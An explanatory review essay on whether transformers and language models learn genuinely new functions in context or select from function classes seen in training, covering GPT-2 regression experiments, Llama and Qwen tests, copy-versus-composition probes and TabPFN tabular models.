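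The failure of the model trained without sums conflicts with a result in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, where a GPT-2 model trained on three cosines separately predicted their mixtures almost perfectly. The reason for the disagreement is unclear, but both outcomes are compatible with the training loss. Once the prompt is long enough, a model that picks one wave and a model that fits all the coefficients at once both have zero error on a single noiseless wave, and they differ only on sums. In short prompts, picking one wave is more accurate, so training may favor it.

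To test practical tasks, Zhang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2 to call software tools. They trained one version on requests needing a single call and another on requests needing several, then tested both on new requests needing several calls. Adding 16 examples of such requests to the prompt raised the first version's accuracy from 24.1% to 26.3% and the second's from 29.0% to 32.0%. The direction agrees with the experiments on waves, but the effect is far smaller.

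### The best fit from the wrong class

*Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model predicts when no function class it was trained on contains the target. The researchers trained three GPT-2 models on 20-dimensional inputs. The first learned linear functions, the second weighted sums of the squared inputs, and the third small neural networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

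They tested each model on all three classes. For comparison, they fitted a function from the model's training class to the prompt's examples by gradient descent. As prompts grew longer, the transformer's error on an unfamiliar class approached the error of this function. A model trained on linear functions thus behaved like linear regression, even when the labels were quadratic.

A linear fit is useless for predicting a weighted sum of squares when the inputs are normally distributed and centred on zero, because the best linear function through the origin is then zero everywhere. Even with unlimited examples, a model that fits a linear function this way would do no better than one that always predicts zero.

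The shape of the error curve is stronger evidence. When tested on a new class, the models trained on linear and quadratic functions had a sharp peak in error at exactly 20 examples, as least squares does. With 20 examples and 20 coefficients, least squares fits every label exactly, including the part that no function in the class can explain, which often requires very large coefficients. If the unexplained part behaved like independent noise with variance 1, it would add an expected squared error of 1.1 with 10 examples, 18 with 18 examples, 20 with 22 examples and 1.05 with 40, and the expectation would be infinite at 20. The peak is in the same place for the quadratic class because it also has 20 coefficients, one for each squared input.

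Wang and colleagues also tested whether more training functions would help. They trained models on up to about a million different linear functions, far above the threshold that Raventós and colleagues had found, but performance on quadratic functions and ReLU networks did not improve. They present this as a refutation of Raventós and colleagues, but the results are compatible, because that threshold concerned only new linear functions.

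### How a model trained on several classes chooses

Wang and colleagues trained a fourth GPT-2 model on all three classes and tested it on four other classes: weighted sums of square roots, weighted sums of cubes, linear functions plus quadratic ones, and networks with smooth sigmoid units. On each, it did about as well as the best single-class model, which was always the one trained on ReLU networks.

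They explain this preference with a theorem about a simpler setting. The training functions are linear and come in groups. The weight vectors in group m are normally distributed around a centre w_m with variance σ_w² in every direction, and the labels have noise variance σ². Each group also has its own typical inputs. The predictor with the lowest training loss fits the prompt once for each group and takes a weighted average of the results. According to the theorem, a group gets more weight if its central function has a low error on the prompt's examples. According to a related lemma, it also gets more weight if its typical inputs resemble those in the prompt.

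The theorem's assumptions, which the paper calls mild, together limit it to one-dimensional inputs that are each either 1 or −1. One assumption requires the smallest eigenvalue of x_i x_iᵀ to be at least 1 for every example, which is impossible in more than one dimension because that matrix has rank one. Another requires the sum of these matrices over N examples to equal N times the identity.

The conclusion holds much more widely, because the condition on the sum is sufficient by itself. If E_α and E_β are the mean squared errors of two groups' central functions on the prompt, a direct calculation with normal distributions shows that the labels change the log of the ratio of the groups' weights by

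$$
\Psi_w = \frac{N\,(E_\beta - E_\alpha)}{2\,(\sigma^2 + N\sigma_w^2)} .
$$

The preference for group α over group β is positive exactly when α has the lower error. If every group contains one function, σ_w is zero, the preference grows in proportion to N, and the predictor soon settles on a single function. If each group contains a spread of functions, the preference levels off at (E_β − E_α)/(2σ_w²). The choice of group then matters less, because the fit within each group adapts to the examples.

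Every group in this setting consists of linear functions, so the theorem covers only a choice between regions of one class. The evidence for a choice between different classes comes from the experiments.

### New labels need a familiar rule

Researchers have often taken success with meaningless labels, such as "foo" and "bar" in Gao and Gao's experiments, as a sign that language models learn new tasks from the prompt. Wang and colleagues built a numerical version to test this. Each label is a vector from a fixed list. To find its position in the list, the model multiplies ⟨w, x⟩ by 0.4, where w is hidden, rounds down, and adds an offset that stays the same throughout the prompt. The rounded number stands for the real category, such as "positive", and the offset turns it into an arbitrary name.

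Three models were trained with offsets from 100 up to 200, 1,000 or 2,000, then tested with offsets around 3,000, so that none of the test labels had occurred in training. Only the model trained on the widest range did well. It had learned to find an example in the query's category and copy its label, whatever the label was.

When Wang and colleagues replaced ⟨w, x⟩ with a quadratic function, training on a wider range of labels no longer helped, even though the prompt still contained the correct label. The model could copy an unfamiliar label only if it could match the query to the right examples, which required a rule it had learned in training. If the underlying categories are familiar, success with labels such as "foo" and "bar" is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a new rule.

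The same paper tested the language model Llama-3-8B on a rule that was unlikely to have appeared in its training data. The rule assigned one of ten label words to each of 1,000 input words. It took the first 30 of the 4,096 numbers that represent the input word inside the model, used a random matrix to convert them into ten scores, and chose the label with the highest score. Accuracy stayed near 10%, the level of chance. It was much higher when the same kind of word pairs repeated in the prompt, so that the model could copy the answer.

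Wang and colleagues argue that the failure comes from the rule's novelty, because a GPT-2 model trained on such rules can learn them in context. But that model received vectors with only 20 entries, all of which mattered. Llama-3-8B had to find the 30 relevant entries among 4,096 and then estimate 300 random coefficients. The entries also have no meaning that someone could discover by reading the words. The result shows that Llama-3-8B can't learn this rule from a prompt, but it is little evidence of whether the model can learn new rules that are easier to express in terms of the words themselves.

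### Language models on random curves

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers gave Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters up to 49 pairs of numbers, written as text, and asked for the value at a new input. They drew the functions from Gaussian processes, which are distributions over random curves in which a kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. Some curves were very smooth and others were jagged.

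The two baselines were the nearest-neighbour rule and Gaussian-process regression matched to the curves' true distribution. The models' errors were well below those of the nearest-neighbour rule and fell toward those of Gaussian-process regression as examples accumulated. The two larger models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest.

However, the nearest-neighbour rule is a very low bar in this experiment. According to the paper, the functions and the noise both had a variance of 0.001. The expected absolute errors then follow from the properties of the normal distribution:

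| Predictor | Expected absolute error |
| --- | --- |
| The exact function | 0.025 |
| Zero, whatever the examples | 0.036 |
| Nearest neighbour, at the same input | 0.036 |
| Nearest neighbour, at an input with an uncorrelated value | 0.050 |

Copying a label also copies its noise, so with these variances the nearest-neighbour rule never does better than ignoring the examples and answering zero. A model can therefore beat it without learning anything about the curve. Approaching Gaussian-process regression is a more meaningful result, but the error only falls from 0.036 when ignoring the examples to 0.025 when knowing the function.

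Accuracy was no worse for functions of four variables, which especially impresses Akata and colleagues. With 49 examples spread over four dimensions, however, the closest one is typically more than 7 units from the query. By the paper's formula for the smoother kernel, function values at points that far apart have a correlation of about 3%, so the examples carry almost no information about the answer, and a prediction near zero is close to the best possible.

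Other model families did less well. Among the Llama models, only the one with 70 billion parameters occasionally beat the nearest-neighbour rule. The Gemma models did better than the Llama models. The Mistral models did very poorly, and the larger one did worse than the smaller. The difference between the Llama and Qwen results therefore seems to come partly from the model. It probably also comes from the task, since ordinary text contains many numerical series but no random matrices acting on a model's internal representations.

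After supervised fine-tuning on smooth curves, Qwen-3-8B had lower errors on new smooth curves, but its predictions on jagged curves became less plausible under the very smooth kernels. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded predictions close to the correct value, improved both. How broadly a model learns may therefore depend on the training method as well as on the functions in the data.

### Copying an example or applying a rule

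Numerical accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model has found the rule. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed prompts in which copying and applying a rule give different answers. Each prompt defines made-up word endings for "small", "big", "one" and "many", shows three of the four combinations on invented words, and leaves the model to supply the fourth. If "big" is "-or", "one" is "-um" and "many" is "-nak", then "wug" should become "wug-or-nak" for "big" and "many". A model that copies the closest example, for "big" and "one", gives "wug-or-um".

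The study, published in October 2026, covered 17 models. Six strongly favored the copied answer, eight strongly favored the correct one, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions.

Yang, Guo and colleagues tracked this change through pretraining in one model, OLMo-2-7B. Early versions relied mainly on the closest example. Somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens (words or word pieces), the word in the question that named the requested value began to matter more. Accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could reliably write the missing form at about 3.6 trillion. A model can therefore stop relying on the nearest example long before it can construct an answer that the prompt doesn't contain.

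Smaller models also received extra training. Ordinary text that defines and later uses new terms made no difference, but synthetic documents that defined word endings and then included questions about them enabled the models to produce the correct form. A different set of exercises, in which real documents defined new terms, helped models follow redefined labels but did not change how they handled the word endings. Suppressing the attention heads that favoured copying changed the balance between the two answers but did not enable the models to produce the correct form. As with sums of waves, practice with one version of an operation helped models handle new instances of it but did not carry over to every related task.

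Tests with richer material suggest that stronger models also had limits. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that open-weight models could represent new meanings defined in a prompt but could not use them in simple tasks. Even the best reasoning models in the study could not use such patterns reliably. In *CL-bench* (2026), a set of 1,899 tasks that require new knowledge from a supplied text, the best model at the time, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Both results date from February 2026, so they are a poor guide to the newest models. The *CL-bench* tasks are also difficult in other ways, so failing one needn't mean that a model couldn't learn an unfamiliar rule.

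### The problem of showing that a function is new

An experimenter who trains a small transformer can list every class of functions used in training, but nobody can do this for a language model trained on much of the internet. Random numbers or invented words can ensure that the particular function is new to the language model, but not that the kind of function is. For example, text about grammar already contains many examples of endings that combine, and tables of measurements contain many smooth curves.

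Wang and colleagues make this point about earlier reports that language models can learn new tasks. In one report, models identified who wrote private messages that could not have been in the training data. But that data may well have included other text about identifying authors by their style. Likewise, when a model predicts a new nonlinear function, its training data may have included statistical data from many similar functions.

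Failure on a new kind of function doesn't show that novelty caused the failure. Llama-3-8B may fail on random word categories because they are new, because the relevant numbers are hard for it to use, or because the prompt is too short. Wang and colleagues showed that GPT-2 can learn the task after training, so the task isn't impossible for every transformer. It would be more convincing to train Llama-3-8B itself on some rules of this kind and test it on others, with the same inputs and number of examples.

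When the training text is unavailable, researchers can instead design a task in which familiar strategies give different answers, as Yang, Guo and colleagues did. The model's answers then show which strategy it used, but not whether it learned that strategy from similar tasks in its training data.

### Tabular models trained on synthetic functions

Tabular foundation models, which predict one column of a table from example rows, avoid much of this difficulty. Many train only on artificial tables, so researchers can inspect the program that generates the training functions. Prior Labs, which develops the TabPFN models, notes that no test datasets leaked into the training of TabPFN-2.6 because it used only artificial tables.

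Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a program that generates the model's training tables. The program draws a random network of variables connected by arrows, fills the starting variables with noise, and calculates the others by passing values along the arrows through randomly chosen functions. It then selects some variables as input columns and another as the target. TabPFN-3 trained on more than 8 trillion tokens of such data.

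On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets, TabPFN-3 beat carefully tuned ensembles of decision trees in at least 80% of comparisons. It won 56% of comparisons with AutoGluon, which spent four hours combining and tuning several models for each dataset. It also ranked first across 274 datasets on a second benchmark, TALENT. The real tables did not come from the generator, so these results are good evidence that training on a broad artificial distribution can prepare a model for many functions that nobody chose in advance.

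Prior Labs' *Changelog* (2026) lists a newer version, TabPFN-3.5, released in September 2026 with support for up to 20,000 input columns. Other new tabular models have since scored higher than TabPFN-3 on TabArena.

For classification, TabPFN-3's final prediction is an attention-weighted average of the example rows' labels, which is a form of look-up. The weights can depend on the labels, as in other deep transformers, so the norm bound for a single function does not apply.

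The history of TabPFN also suggests that a model can struggle with functions its training data covers poorly. TabPFN-2.5 handled slow waves well but struggled with rapidly oscillating functions. Prior Labs added better oscillating functions to the training-data generator, and TabPFN-3 then did well at all frequencies. It also added tasks in which the test rows lie outside the range of the examples, and reports that TabPFN-3 can extrapolate, unlike most other tabular models. Both changes came with a new architecture, so the data may not account for all of the improvement. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) raises the same problem with the earlier TabPFN v2, whose developers improved the generator and the architecture together.

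*Seldon TFM family* (2026), which introduces another group of tabular models, states the general condition that the model works on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those from the generator. No one has a direct measure of this resemblance, so developers judge it largely by results on real data. The TALENT comparison left out 26 datasets because developers of TabPFN and a related model had used them during development. A model trained without real data can therefore still reflect real tables through its developers' choices.

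Synthetic functions may not be the only way to get broad coverage. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites a competitive model trained on real tables, and evidence that further training on real tables improved TabPFN v2. It adds that language models adapted to tables do worse than specialised models when there are enough examples. Training on a large amount of text apparently doesn't replace training on the relevant kind of function.

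### Selection or learning?

The evidence that models select from function classes seen in training, rather than learn new ones, is strongest for small transformers. When a function lay outside every training class, more examples brought the model closer to the best fit from a familiar class, not to the function itself. A model trained on a million linear functions did not learn to predict quadratic ones. The peak in error at 20 examples is especially hard to explain if the model was learning the new class, because a method suited to that class would not be expected to fail there.

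A model can select functions it never saw in training, because training can teach an operation or a way of fitting that can apply well beyond the functions in the data. A transformer trained on one kind of sum could predict other sums, and Goddard and colleagues found that training on linear functions from part of the space could prepare a model for the rest. The boundary of a "familiar class" therefore has to be found by experiment, since the list of training functions doesn't determine it.

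The distinction also matters less as the class gets richer. With enough hidden units, ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. A model that selects the best ReLU network for a prompt can therefore approximate a cubic function without training on cubics. This may be why the model trained on ReLU networks did best on all four new classes. TabPFN's success on real tables probably has a similar explanation.

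In such cases, the model lacks an efficient description of the new function. A method designed for weighted sums of 20 cubes can recover such a function from 20 noiseless examples, whereas a general approximation in 20 dimensions may need far more. The two readings therefore differ most in how quickly the error should fall. If the model has learned the new class, its error should drop almost to zero once the examples determine the function, but if it is fitting a familiar class, the error should level off or fall slowly, depending on how well that class can approximate the target.
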